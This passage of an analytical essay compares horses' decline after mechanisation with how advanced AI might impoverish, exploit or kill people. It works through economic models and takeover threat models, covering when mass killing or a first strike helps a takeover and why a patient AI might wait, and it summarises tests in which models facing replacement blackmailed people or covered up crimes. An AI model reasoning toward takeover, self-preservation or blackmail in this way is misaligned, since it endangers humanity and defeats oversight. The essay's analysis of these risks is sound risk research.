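When $q$ is below one, breeding a horse costs more than buying one. A lasting 10% fall in $q$ reduced the number of colts per horse by roughly 7 to 9%. By about 1930 breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million horse and mule colts needed each year to maintain the population. The animals' average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. Horses could not make up the shortfall by breeding on their own, because people had castrated most of the males. In 1920 the country had more than 8 million geldings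 and 129,000 stallions.

Owners also had many horses killed, mainly towards the end of the decline. In 1940 slaughterhouses killed about 19,000 horses and mules, equal to 6% of that year's fall in numbers. By the 1950s slaughter accounted for 40 to 50% of the yearly fall in most years, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Csorba's yearly figures add up to about 3.4 million animals slaughtered between 1940 and 1958, or roughly 30% of the decline. The rest came from old animals dying without being replaced.

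This was competition for feed and pasture, but unlike the Aboriginal Tasmanians, most of the 26.7 million horses existed only because people had bred them to work. Owners stopped keeping them when their work was no longer worth the feed.

### Kept for pleasure

People now keep horses mostly for sport, recreation and therapy. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) credits their survival largely to how they "tug at the human heart". Annual registrations of Thoroughbred foals, which are bred for racing, rose from about 2,000 in the 1920s to more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, while farmers were getting rid of their work animals.

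Mules had fewer admirers than horses, and their numbers fell by a larger share. The 1944 newspaper report *Show Less Horses* gives peaks of 21.4 million farm horses in 1915 and 5.9 million mules in 1925. By the 2022 farm census, horses had fallen 89% from their peak and mules at least 95%. The mule figure is a minimum because the census counts mules, burros and donkeys together.

Affection has kept horses far from extinction, but their numbers have still fallen. US Equestrian reported an estimate of 9.2 million in 2005, and American Horse Publications' *Results from the 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study Released* gives 7.2 million for 2017 and 6.6 million for 2023. New registrations in eleven leading breeds fell from about 265,000 in 2006 to 140,000 in 2011, after the financial crisis, and have not recovered. Horses kept for pleasure are a luxury, so families buy fewer of them when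 money is short.

People differ from horses in ways that ought to help them. A horse owned nothing and its earnings went to its owner, so it could not save for a time when its work was no longer needed. It also could not bargain over its feed or look for a better employer. People can do all of this, and some own land or shares that would support them without a wage. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people have other income, such as returns on investments. All three work at Mechanize, a company that is trying to automate jobs. Their argument depends on people keeping what they own, whereas the older argument from comparative advantage is supposed to apply even to people who have only their labour to sell.

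### What comparative advantage guarantees

Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or mend 10 coats, while a person can write one report or mend one coat. For each coat mended, the machine writes ten fewer reports and the person writes only one fewer, so the person has a comparative advantage in mending. If they trade each coat for more than one report but fewer than ten, both do better than they would by working separately.

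The machine's owner still won't pay more for a mended coat than it would cost to have the machine do it. If an hour of machine time costs $c$, and at some task a person produces $h$ an hour and the machine produces $m$, the person's hourly wage $w$ at that task has a ceiling:

$$w \le c\,\frac{h}{m}$$

If machine time costs $1 an hour, a person can earn at most one cent an hour from reports or ten cents from coats. The theory of comparative advantage correctly implies that the person should make coats. But if food and shelter cost the equivalent of $1 for each hour worked, the person will starve even though they gain from every trade.

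Farm horses ended up in much this position. In 1956 American farmers still used horses or mules on about 12% of the land they sowed with corn and cotton planters, because planting is light work, where the animals were at the least disadvantage. But two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so for fewer than ten days that year, though they had to feed them every day.

Barnett (2025) warns in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that the same could happen to people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means machines that could replace human workers in every task. Barnett accepts that wages rose through two centuries of automation. Earlier machines took over only some tasks, which often made the remaining human work more valuable.

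Wages could stay high if machine time were scarce. If an hour of it could earn $1,000 doing something else, the ceiling for mending coats would be $100 an hour. But Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If the cost of machine time fell that fast, the $100 ceiling would drop to about 60 cents in two years. Machine time might not get cheaper that quickly, because new and more valuable uses could keep the chips busy. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could be enough to run between 33 and 171 million copies of leading AI models at once, or billions of copies of more efficient ones. AI labour could therefore be scarce or plentiful within a few years, depending on which models people want to use.

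The ceiling disappears for any task that machines cannot do at all, because no machine can undercut the person. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that people will keep an advantage for a time in checking the work of AI systems and in deciding what those systems should aim for. Both draw on experience of living in the physical world. The paper calls this advantage "strictly provisional", because AI systems may learn the same things from detailed simulations. Horses had a similar temporary advantage in weeding between crop rows, which machines could not do until 1924.

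### The hectare that feeds five people

Low wages are most dangerous when the price of food is rising. Suppose a hectare of rented land grows enough food for five people, who can earn $10,000 a year between them. A company offers the landowner $15,000 a year to cover the hectare with solar panels and computers. The tenants cannot match this even if they spend everything they earn on rent.

The company may still want to hire the five people. If using machines would cost $12,000 for the same work, the company saves $2,000 by paying the five $10,000 in total, and they are better off than with no job. Both sides gain, as the theory of comparative advantage predicts. But if all farmland now rents for $15,000 a hectare, their wages will pay for only two-thirds of a hectare, which feeds three of them.

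The result is the same if an AI owns the land and has to feed its workers from it. Their work is worth at most $12,000, but the AI could rent out the land that feeds them for $15,000, so it gains if it stops growing their food.

More generally, suppose a hectare feeds $n$ people, each of whom can earn $y$ a year, and another use of the land would pay $r$. The people can afford to stay only if

$$n\,y \ge r$$

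AI might raise $n$ as well as $r$. If better farming let the same hectare feed fifty people, each would need only $300 worth of land a year, and five people earning $2,000 each could easily pay for their food. So cheap labour does not by itself mean hunger. People who live on their wages are in danger if industry bids up the price of land faster than farmers learn to get more food from it. People who owned the hectare would receive the higher rent as income, for as long as they could keep the land.

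### Thompson's models of an AI that exploits people

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) argues that a powerful AI could have selfish reasons not to ruin people. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, wrote the first version in 2025 and revised it in June 2026. He starts from the pessimistic assumptions that the AI is far more capable than people, wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. For example, it might want people's zinc to make paperclips.

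In Thompson's starting model, a government can punish the AI for stealing zinc. People will punish the theft if doing so leaves them better off than letting it go. The AI anticipates their choice, so it buys the zinc if they would punish theft and steals it if they would not. Thompson then builds three models in which punishment is useless.

**Rival AIs.** In the first of these models, several equally strong AIs each control their own area. The local AI can take everything at once or "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. If it takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less, and they never bring it back. Let $S$ be what the AI gets from taking everything once, $s$ its income in each later period, and $T$ its income in every period if it skims. Thompson assumes that $S > T > s$. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures patience: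 it is the value today of one unit of income in the next period. Skimming pays at least as well as taking everything if

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta} \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad \delta \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}$$

With invented values of 100 for $S$, 30 for $T$ and 10 for $s$, the AI skims if $\delta$ is at least 0.78. When $\delta$ is 0.9, skimming is worth 300 in total and taking everything is worth 190. When $\delta$ is 0.5, skimming is worth 60 and taking everything is worth 110, so an impatient AI takes everything.

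**A single AI with a lasting stake.** Here people have nowhere to flee, because one AI dominates or the AIs collude. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in the country's prosperity. People who lose everything have little reason or ability to produce more, so the AI's later income falls to $s$ even though nobody has left. The condition is the same as before, except that the AI now taxes people instead of skimming. The AI never trades honestly in either model, because Thompson assumes that taking is always more profitable than paying.

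Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. It might even commit itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would dare to produce more. He also warns against the proposal to make AIs safer by building them to care only about the near future. Such AIs may be less inclined to seek power, but they would have more reason to plunder if they got it. However, even an AI that could last indefinitely would have less reason to be patient if it expected a rival or a newer model to replace it soon.

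**An AI with no lasting stake.** In the last model the AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs are competing for the same zinc. People move first and produce only enough for themselves, because the AI would take everything if they produced a lot. The AI can then steal the little they have, ignore them or pay in advance for zinc. If it pays, people deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise seize what they own. Thompson adapted this model from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

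Let $E$ be the value of the traded zinc to the AI, $I$ what it gets by ignoring people, and $\beta$ its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. It pays in advance if

$$\beta \ge \frac{I}{E}$$

If trade is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 30, the AI trades as long as waiting reduces the zinc's value by 40% or less.

| Model | Patient AI | Impatient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AIs | Skims, and people stay | Takes everything, then people move production to a rival |
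| Single AI with a lasting stake | Taxes people | Takes everything, then whatever they still produce |
| AI with one opportunity to take | Pays in advance, and people deliver | Ignores people, who produce only for themselves |

Thompson's payoffs don't clearly support his claim that human welfare gets worse from each model to the next. In the last model, a patient AI pays for its zinc, which gives people the best result they can get, and an impatient one leaves them alone. Both look better than paying tribute for ever to the AI in the second model. The payoffs are also not on a common scale across the models, so the ranking is better understood as a judgement about bargaining power. People do lose a means of protection each time: first punishment, then escape, then the AI's interest in their future.

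He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. An AI strong enough to take everything would therefore not necessarily do so.

### If machines can do the work

In these three models, people are protected only because the AI needs something they produce. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote about comparative advantage. He argues that a superintelligence might be better than people at producing zinc but would leave it to them, because its processing power would be more valuable for interstellar engineering.

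That compares the miner with the wrong competitor. The AI could design a simple mining machine once and build thousands of copies, without spending its best thinking on digging, just as a farmer could replace his horse without pulling the plough himself. The miner's work is worth no more to the AI than it would cost to use the cheapest machine that could do the same work. If the miner's food and land cost more than that, the AI gains by building the machine.

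Thompson's condition assumes that the AI's income falls to a low level, $s$, after it ruins people. Machines that can take over the work raise $s$, even after subtracting what they cost to build. In the example above, raising $s$ from 10 to 25 raises the patience required, measured by the discount factor, from 0.78 to 0.93. Once $s$ reaches 30, the same as the income from taxing people, no discount factor below 1 is high enough, so patience no longer protects anyone. It could even hurt people, because a patient AI is more willing to pay for machines that take decades to earn back their cost.

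The other two models fail in a similar way. Rival AIs would compete to attract people only while people produced more than they cost to keep. In the last model, a cheap mining machine raises $I$, what the AI gets without human help. If $I$ rises from 30 to 45, the AI trades only if waiting reduces the zinc's value by 10% or less, and it never trades if $I$ is above 50.

Being ignored may then be the best that people can hope for, but it is safe only if the AI has no use for the place where they live. Thompson points out that an AI cannot steal zinc that people have not yet produced. But it can take the ore in the ground and the fields above it, which exist whether or not anyone works. Refusing to work would not have saved the five tenants' hectare, because the company wanted the site. Withholding labour would not have helped the Tasmanians either, because the sheep farmers did not need it.

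Thompson extends his second model to slavery. He argues that an AI that owned people would provide food, health care and education if these made them more productive over time. Farmers treated working horses in much the same way. They benefited from the work, fed the animals enough to keep going and planned years ahead. Horses lost this protection when tractors made a horse's work worth less than its feed, even though farmers were no less patient than before.

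The models are more convincing for the years before that point. An AI that relied on people to mine ore, build chips and repair power stations would harm itself by ruining those people, and they could bargain by threatening to stop work. How long this lasted would depend mainly on how soon robots became cheap and reliable enough to do this physical work, including making more robots.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to do less damage, provided that the deal didn't cost too much to write and enforce, and that greater harm would give them a stronger incentive to pay. But they would also need something to pay with, and an AI that makes everything it wants for itself has little reason to accept human money or labour. It could also take any human land it wanted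 without a deal.

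## An AI that kills people because they are a threat

An AI that no longer needed human work could still have a reason to kill people, because they might switch it off, fight it or build a replacement. Writers on AI mostly discuss this as part of an AI takeover, in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power.

Colonists in Tasmania killed out of fear even though they vastly outnumbered their opponents, because each shepherd in a remote hut was still vulnerable. An AI might be vulnerable in a similar way for a while. Whether it would kill people would depend on how long that period lasted and whether it had an easier way to make itself safe.

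### People could build a rival

Nate Soares's main argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* is about resources, but he also argues that people could be a threat to a superintelligence because they could build another one. The second AI might be a match for the first, even if people were not. The first AI could watch everyone and stop any such project, but clever people would keep trying to get round the surveillance, and Soares thinks killing people would be much easier.

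This partly answers Bales's point that a strong enough AI has nothing to fear from people. The danger people pose depends on both how well they can fight and what they can build.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment under the post. He argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources on security. Another commenter suggested that the AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every person, which would not take much energy compared with the energy in that person's food.

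A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, so eight billion people need about 0.8 trillion watts. If the police used the same amount, they would take about two parts in a thousand trillion of the sun's output, which supports Christiano's figure, and about 4% of the energy that humanity uses today. With current hardware, they would need about 40% of today's energy use if each person were guarded by one leading AI chip, which draws roughly a kilowatt. Guarding everyone would therefore be trivial for an AI with industry across the solar system, but a heavy burden for one that had just seized power and had only human power stations.

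An AI in that position might not need to guard everyone. Training a leading AI model takes large data centres full of advanced chips, and only a few factories can make those chips. An AI that had taken over would probably want the data centres and factories anyway, and seizing them would set back any rival project by years. But people would still know how to build AI, and somebody might find a method efficient enough to run on the billions of chips in phones and home computers. Soares's argument is a good reason for an AI to take away people's means of building a rival, but it is a reason to kill them only if the AI can't do that reliably.

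### The danger is greatest at middling strength

Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, suggests that killing large numbers of people may also help an AI take over in the first place, at least for some ways of doing so. He expects more deaths if the AI systems are weaker, because they would find it harder to be confident of winning without mass killing. An AI that had gained most but not all of the power might also make its position safer by exterminating most people. Greenblatt is very unsure about the scale, and a takeover might kill most of humanity or almost nobody.

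Christiano also thinks killing is more useful to weaker AI systems. He adds that such a system might threaten people to make them back down, and might carry out some of its threats. Carrying them out could cause mass death, but an AI that relied on threats would have a reason to leave survivors, since threats don't work on people who have nothing left to lose.

A very weak AI has the most to fear from people, but it can't defeat them. The danger from a deadly takeover is the chance that the AI wins multiplied by the chance that it has to kill on a large scale to do so. Some invented values show how this works:

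| Strength of the AI | Chance that it wins | Chance that winning requires mass killing | Chance of a deadly takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2% | 90% | About 2% |
| Middling | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Very strong | 99% | 2% | About 2% |

Other values would move or lower the peak, but the danger will be small at both ends as long as a very weak AI almost never wins and a very strong one almost never needs to kill.

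The table leaves out takeovers that fail, and Greenblatt thinks these could kill many people too. If there were many rogue AI systems, it would be more likely that at least one stood to gain from a disaster such as a pandemic. He points out that safety measures might reduce these deaths even if they didn't prevent a takeover in the long run.

One commenter on Soares's post argued that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity may well be unable to do it. If so, in many futures with an all-powerful AI, people would already have survived an attack by a weaker one. That would probably lead them to restrict AI much more tightly. The restrictions could prevent another attempt, but they would also give any system that still sought power more reason to see people as a threat.

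The same reasoning suggests that a patient AI should avoid fighting while it is only moderately strong. If it expected its position to keep improving, it would do better to cooperate, grow stronger and take over later with little bloodshed.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

An AI that expected its position to get worse would have less reason to wait. Political scientists developed a theory about this to explain wars between states. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so if both have a fair idea of who would win, they should be able to find a deal that leaves each better off than a war would. If they fight anyway, something must have prevented a deal. James Fearon, who set out the theory in the 1990s, argued that one obstacle is a shift in power. The side that is getting stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody will be able to hold it to the promise.

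Let everything the two sides could fight over have a total value of 1. The declining side would win a war with probability $p_1$ if it fought now and $p_2$ if it fought later. A war would reduce the declining side's payoff by $c_D$ and the rising side's by $c_R$. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out whatever the two sides gain while they wait.

Fighting now is worth $p_1 - c_D$ to the declining side. If it waits, the rising side will be able to get $1 - p_2 - c_R$ by fighting, and won't accept less than that in a deal. The most that the declining side can hope to keep is then $p_2 + c_R$. It does better by attacking now if

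$$p_1 - p_2 > c_D + c_R$$

In other words, it attacks if it expects to lose more from the shift in power than the war would cost both sides together.

Suppose an AI that has escaped its developers' control would have a 60% chance of winning a war against people now, but only 20% next year, when people will have better defences. The winner would get everything at stake, which is worth 1, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Attacking now is worth 0.5 to the AI and waiting is worth at most 0.3, so it attacks. War now is worth only 0.3 to people, so both sides would prefer a deal that gave the AI 0.55 and people 0.45. But the AI has no way to make people keep to the deal next year, when they could get 0.7 by fighting. If the AI's chance of winning were going to fall only to 50%, waiting could be worth up to 0.6, and it would have no reason to hurry.

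Soares's rival superintelligence is an extreme example of such a shift. Humanity could promise never to build one, but the promise would have to bind every government and company for as long as the first AI existed.

Power could also shift toward the AI. People, as the declining side, would then have a reason to shut it down while they can. An AI that expects this may attack first, even if it would have preferred a peaceful settlement. An unstoppable AI would not have this reason to attack first, since a human attack would achieve nothing.

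Greenblatt argues that impatient AI systems, which care mainly about the near future, would be less interested in taking over and more willing to accept deals from people. Such a system would put a high value on what it could get while it waited, which the formula leaves out. If people kept their side of a deal straight away, it would not need to trust them to do so next year. In Thompson's economic models, by contrast, impatient AIs are the ones that plunder. Both conclusions can be correct, because Thompson's AIs already have the power to take everything, while Greenblatt is discussing systems that still have to gain it.

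### Keeping human allies

An AI might kill fewer people because it needed the support of some of them. Greenblatt mentions this as a plausible reason for restraint during a transitional period. Until robots can do the physical work that keeps it running, an AI might be able to kill billions of people but depend on them too much to risk it.

On this account, the danger begins when the AI can manage without human workers and ends when it can contain people with little effort. That period may be very short, because robots that can repair a power station can probably also guard a town. But weapons could arrive long before capable guards, and software that runs factories could arrive before machines that can police eight billion people. The order in which these abilities appear may therefore matter as much as how powerful the AI eventually becomes.

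An AI that needed human allies could look after a few million engineers, technicians and farmers and still kill people who resisted. Its allies would also have to trust its promise to treat them well, which it would have no reason to keep once it could replace them. The Aboriginal envoys who helped to arrange the surrender in Tasmania got no land back for their people. If people expected the AI to break its promise, fewer would help it, which gives it some reason to treat its early allies well.

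If several AI systems were fighting one another, an alliance with one of them could make people less safe, because workers who kept that system's power stations running would be a military target for its rivals.

### An AI that wants people dead

An AI might also kill people because it preferred them dead. This motive could persist after the AI was completely secure.

Greenblatt describes two ways an AI might acquire such a preference. First, developers reward a model for certain behaviour during training, and the model may end up caring about something that happened to go along with the reward instead of what the developers intended. People feature heavily in the training of AI models, so some of these accidental preferences could be about people. Second, someone might threaten to have people killed to get something from a third party. The AI could make the threat itself, or another powerful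 system could pay it to carry one out.

Greenblatt thinks both are unlikely. An AI that reflected on an odd preference left over from training would probably settle on something more general than wanting the people now alive to be in a particular state. Threatening to kill a helpless group is only worthwhile if someone powerful cares about that group, and it is hard to see why anyone powerful would care enough. He still gives this motive a 4% chance of causing extinction if AI takes over.

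Even a very weak dislike of people might be enough to lead a powerful AI to kill them, so the possibility shouldn't be dismissed. Christiano points out in his reply to Soares that keeping people alive would take so little of a powerful AI's resources that a slight preference in either direction could decide what happened to them. Most discussion of this point concerns AI systems that slightly want people to survive, but an AI that slightly disliked people could act on that just as easily. Christiano includes AI systems that "may just not like humans very much" in his list of reasons why people might die.

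Some of the outcomes Greenblatt counts here would not be extinction in the ordinary sense. He includes changes that people would consider as bad as death, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain so that they approve of it. A wish to do this is perhaps a more natural result of training than a wish to kill, since developers train models partly on people's approval. The victims would be alive and could have children, though they might no longer be the same people in any sense that mattered to them.

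### Could an AI kill everyone?

In 2025 RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a study of whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by examining how an AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change. They did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction, and they did not estimate how likely an AI was to make the attempt.

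They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and resulting cold, and could rebuild the population.

They considered extinction through a deliberately caused pandemic plausible but very difficult to achieve. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could be enough for the species to eventually recover. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, so the AI would have to find another way to reach them.

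Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if an AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But the team found that industry could produce other greenhouse gases powerful enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to get these gases produced on a huge scale without international monitors stopping it.

The original hypothesis therefore held for nuclear war but not for the other two threats. Vermeer stresses that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems it needed, and persuade people to help while hiding its purpose. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse. The team concluded that an AI lacking even one of these four abilities would fail,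 but that someone could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps without meaning to.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would not need any of these dramatic methods once it was in control. Many historical genocides needed only simple technology, and a ruling AI could turn some people against the rest. If people had permanently lost control, the AI could also take as long as it liked, even billions of years.

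This is a good objection to the idea that people are too scattered for an AI to kill them all. Isolation protects a community from a pandemic that lasts a few years, but not from a patient enemy that controls the rest of the planet. An AI that has already won also doesn't need to hide its plans, so one of Vermeer's four requirements no longer applies.

It is unclear why an AI that killed people only because it feared them would kill all of them. It would lose that motive once it was safe from people for billions of years to come. The people who are hardest to reach are also among the least dangerous, since a few thousand farmers and fishers on remote islands can't build a chip factory. The AI would have reason to stop when the danger from the remaining people no longer justified the effort of finding them, much as commercial hunters stop when the remaining animals are too scarce to hunt profitably.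 By itself, fear of people seems more likely to cause mass death than extinction.

Such killing could lead to extinction in three ways. The AI might overestimate the danger, as the Tasmanian colonists did. It might have machines that could search for survivors with almost no effort, which would make even a negligible danger worth removing. Or the survivors might be so few and so cut off from one another that they died out by chance, as small Neanderthal groups may have done.

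### Tests of models that face replacement

Nobody can yet observe an AI strong enough to take over, but researchers can test whether current models harm people who are about to shut them down or replace them. A model in this position resembles the declining side in a bargain, because it can act now but may not be able to later.

The best-known test is a study of "agentic misalignment" by the AI company Anthropic, released in June 2025. The term refers to AI models acting against a company's interests or people's safety when they face replacement or a conflict between goals. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes how the experimenters gave a model access to the emails of a fictional company, where it could discover that it might be replaced. In many cases the model acted against the company to defend its original goal, and it sometimes resorted to blackmail. The experimenters could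 also read the step-by-step reasoning the model wrote before it acted.

One objection is that the scenario is contrived. The model learns from a single set of emails both that it will be replaced and how it could prevent this. It may treat the scenario as fiction, or do what characters in such stories usually do. Such an opportunity seldom arises in real companies, so the results can't be used to estimate how often deployed models would behave this way. They do show that some models could work out for themselves that harming a person would help them avoid replacement, and then act on it.

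A newer test, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), repeated two of Anthropic's scenarios, about blackmailing an executive and corporate espionage, and had a very different result. It mainly tested whether a new way of prompting models to reason about ethics would reduce harmful actions, compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The experimenters ran each scenario three times with each of four models and each prompting method, for a total of 48 runs.

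No model clearly chose the harmful action, so the experiment could not show whether the new method reduces harm, as the experimenters had predicted. In the espionage scenario, every model refused under both methods. In the blackmail scenario, some answers ran out of space before the model reached a decision, mostly with the new method, which produces longer reasoning. The reasoning in all these unfinished answers was against blackmail.

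This is encouraging, but each model faced the blackmail scenario only six times. A model that blackmails 30% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of never doing so in six runs.

The scenarios had also been public for about a year. Newer models may have learned from discussions of them or may recognise the test, so a refusal could reflect either better values or familiarity. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Familiarity may make models look safer than they are, although the contrived story may have the opposite effect.

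Models have also done harm in other scenarios. *I must delete the evidence*, published two months before the replication, reports AI agents that explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime. Hiding a crime is very different from killing people to stay in power, but this result suggests that a model's refusal to blackmail an executive in a well-known scenario is weak evidence of how it would treat people in an unfamiliar one.

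## An indifferent AI: industrial expansion and the cost of sparing people

An AI could kill everyone while building something else, even if it neither feared nor disliked people. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think this is how humanity would probably die if somebody built an AI much smarter than people. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that such an AI would consume the Earth for resources to pursue its own goal. They don't claim to be certain, and compare the book's title to what you might shout at a friend who is about to drink poison.

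In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that if AI systems had effectively all the power and no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably through industrial expansion. But he thinks they may well have a reason, because keeping people alive would take such a small share of their resources that a very slight motive could be enough. The dispute therefore depends on how large that share would be and whether an AI would want to give it up.

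### Fuel and sunlight

Plants and animals contain energy that an AI could use. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could mine asteroids and burn Earth's forests too, as long as the forests yield more energy than it takes to collect them. This is his reply to the common objection that an AI could leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has far more energy.

The biosphere holds little energy compared with what the sun gives off, though. Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of it releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, which is about right for the average square metre of land. All living things together hold roughly 2 × 10²² joules. The whole Earth absorbs that much energy from the sun in two days, and the sun gives off that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. An AI would therefore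 gain from burning the biosphere mainly at the start, when it was still short of energy. Soares argues that even a small head start could matter, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach, and an AI that started sooner would reach more of them.

Sunlight is a much bigger resource. A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical swarm of solar collectors that surrounds a star and captures its light. If an AI built one around the sun, Earth would freeze even if no machine landed on it.

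An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors could leave a gap so that sunlight still reached Earth. According to Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Earth intercepts about 0.45 billionths of the sun's output, so the AI would give up only about that share of its energy. But it would still have slightly more energy without the gap, and if it placed no value on people's survival, it would have no reason to leave one.

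Burning the biosphere and enclosing the sun both belong to the competition route. Competition for sunlight could also begin much earlier, on the ground. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated on his blog Do the Math in 2011 that covering all of Earth's land with 20% efficient solar panels would produce about 7 × 10¹⁵ watts. That is about 350 times the power people use today, and energy use would reach it after only eight or nine doublings. Murphy asks where anyone would then grow food. People would start to go hungry well before that, once the panels spread from deserts to farmland.

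### Heating the planet

An industry that took no farmland and blocked no sunlight could still make Earth too hot to live on. Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, calls climate damage from rapid industrialisation more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. Yudkowsky has made a similar point about fusion plants and computing centres that expand without limit. Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots* quotes him as saying "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

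Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. If industry adds heat, the planet warms until it again radiates as much as it takes in:

$$T = T_0\left(1 + \frac{P}{S}\right)^{1/4}$$

$T$ is the new average surface temperature and $T_0$ is today's, about 288 kelvin or 15 °C. $S$ is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and $P$ is the heat that industry adds. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so energy use would have to grow about 6,000-fold, or between twelve and thirteen doublings, to match the sunlight. If $P$ equals $S$, $T$ is 288 × 2^(1/4), or about 342 kelvin (69 °C).

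| Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Average surface temperature | Time at 2.3% growth a year | Time if energy use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 times | 8 | 18 °C | 244 years | 8 years |
| 1,024 times | 10 | 27 °C | 305 years | 10 years |
| 4,096 times | 12 | 55 °C | 366 years | 12 years |
| 6,000 times | 12.6 | 69 °C | 383 years | 12.6 years |

Most people would be in serious trouble long before the last row. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), which studies the same problem for Earth-like planets, puts the limit for heat stress at 12 degrees of warming, close to the second row. It puts the start of a "moist greenhouse", in which a planet begins to lose its water to space, at about 42 degrees, close to the third.

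With yearly doubling, energy use would cause only three degrees of warming in the first eight years, but about fifty more in the next four and a half. Anyone who waited for dangerous warming before trying to stop the expansion would have very little time.

The formula assumes that the heat comes from a source such as nuclear fusion, which adds energy that Earth would not otherwise have received. Solar panels on the ground add much less, because most of the light they absorb would have warmed the surface anyway. The formula also treats the greenhouse effect and Earth's reflectivity as constant, but warmer air would hold more water vapour, which traps heat, so the true temperatures could be higher.

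The oceans would delay the warming. If industry released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight, and none of that extra heat escaped, a year of it would warm the top 100 metres of the sea by about 25 degrees, but the whole ocean by less than one degree. The length of the delay would therefore depend on how fast the heat mixed downwards. The delay would hardly matter if industry grew by 2.3% a year, but if industry doubled every year, it could double several more times while the sea was still warming in response to the earlier heat.

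If fusion worked, a shortage of fuel would not stop the warming. The oceans contain deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could fuel the reactors. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that it could release about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, enough to run an industry 6,000 times the size of today's for about four million years.

The growth rate is the least certain part of the calculation. Murphy chose 2.3% a year because it makes energy use grow tenfold every century, and it is below the 2.9% that the United States has averaged since 1650. Starting from the lower energy use of 2011, he found that energy use would match the absorbed sunlight in about 400 years. He wanted to show that growth has to stop, and UC San Diego's *Outer limits diminishing resources* reports that he considers the extrapolation unrealistic. He expects growth to slow mainly because the human population will probably stabilise, but that would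 not slow an industry in which machines build more machines.

Nachtrieb and Smith find that if energy use grew by 15% a year, as they estimate AI's electricity use has done recently, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100 °C in 67 years, compared with 333 years at 3%. But they apply the 15% to all the energy the world uses, and by their figures AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. That is about a quarter of one per cent of all energy. Starting from this smaller base would add about forty years. They also list several things that could slow growth sooner, including the price of electricity and a shortage of new text to train models on.

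World energy use has never come close to doubling every year. Doubling that fast would require robots that could build mines, power stations and more robots with hardly any human labour. Nobody has shown that such an industry could double every year, though there is no known physical reason why it couldn't.

An AI would also have its own reasons to avoid overheating the Earth, since chips are harder to cool in hot surroundings. That would not necessarily protect people, because factories can run at temperatures that would kill everyone outside them. Moving heavy industry into space would help both the AI and people, because machines there can radiate their heat away without warming the planet. Nachtrieb and Smith note that companies are already planning data centres in orbit, partly for this reason. To keep the extra warming under one degree, an AI would have to limit energy use on Earth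 to about 84 times today's level and put the rest elsewhere.

### The price of a habitable Earth

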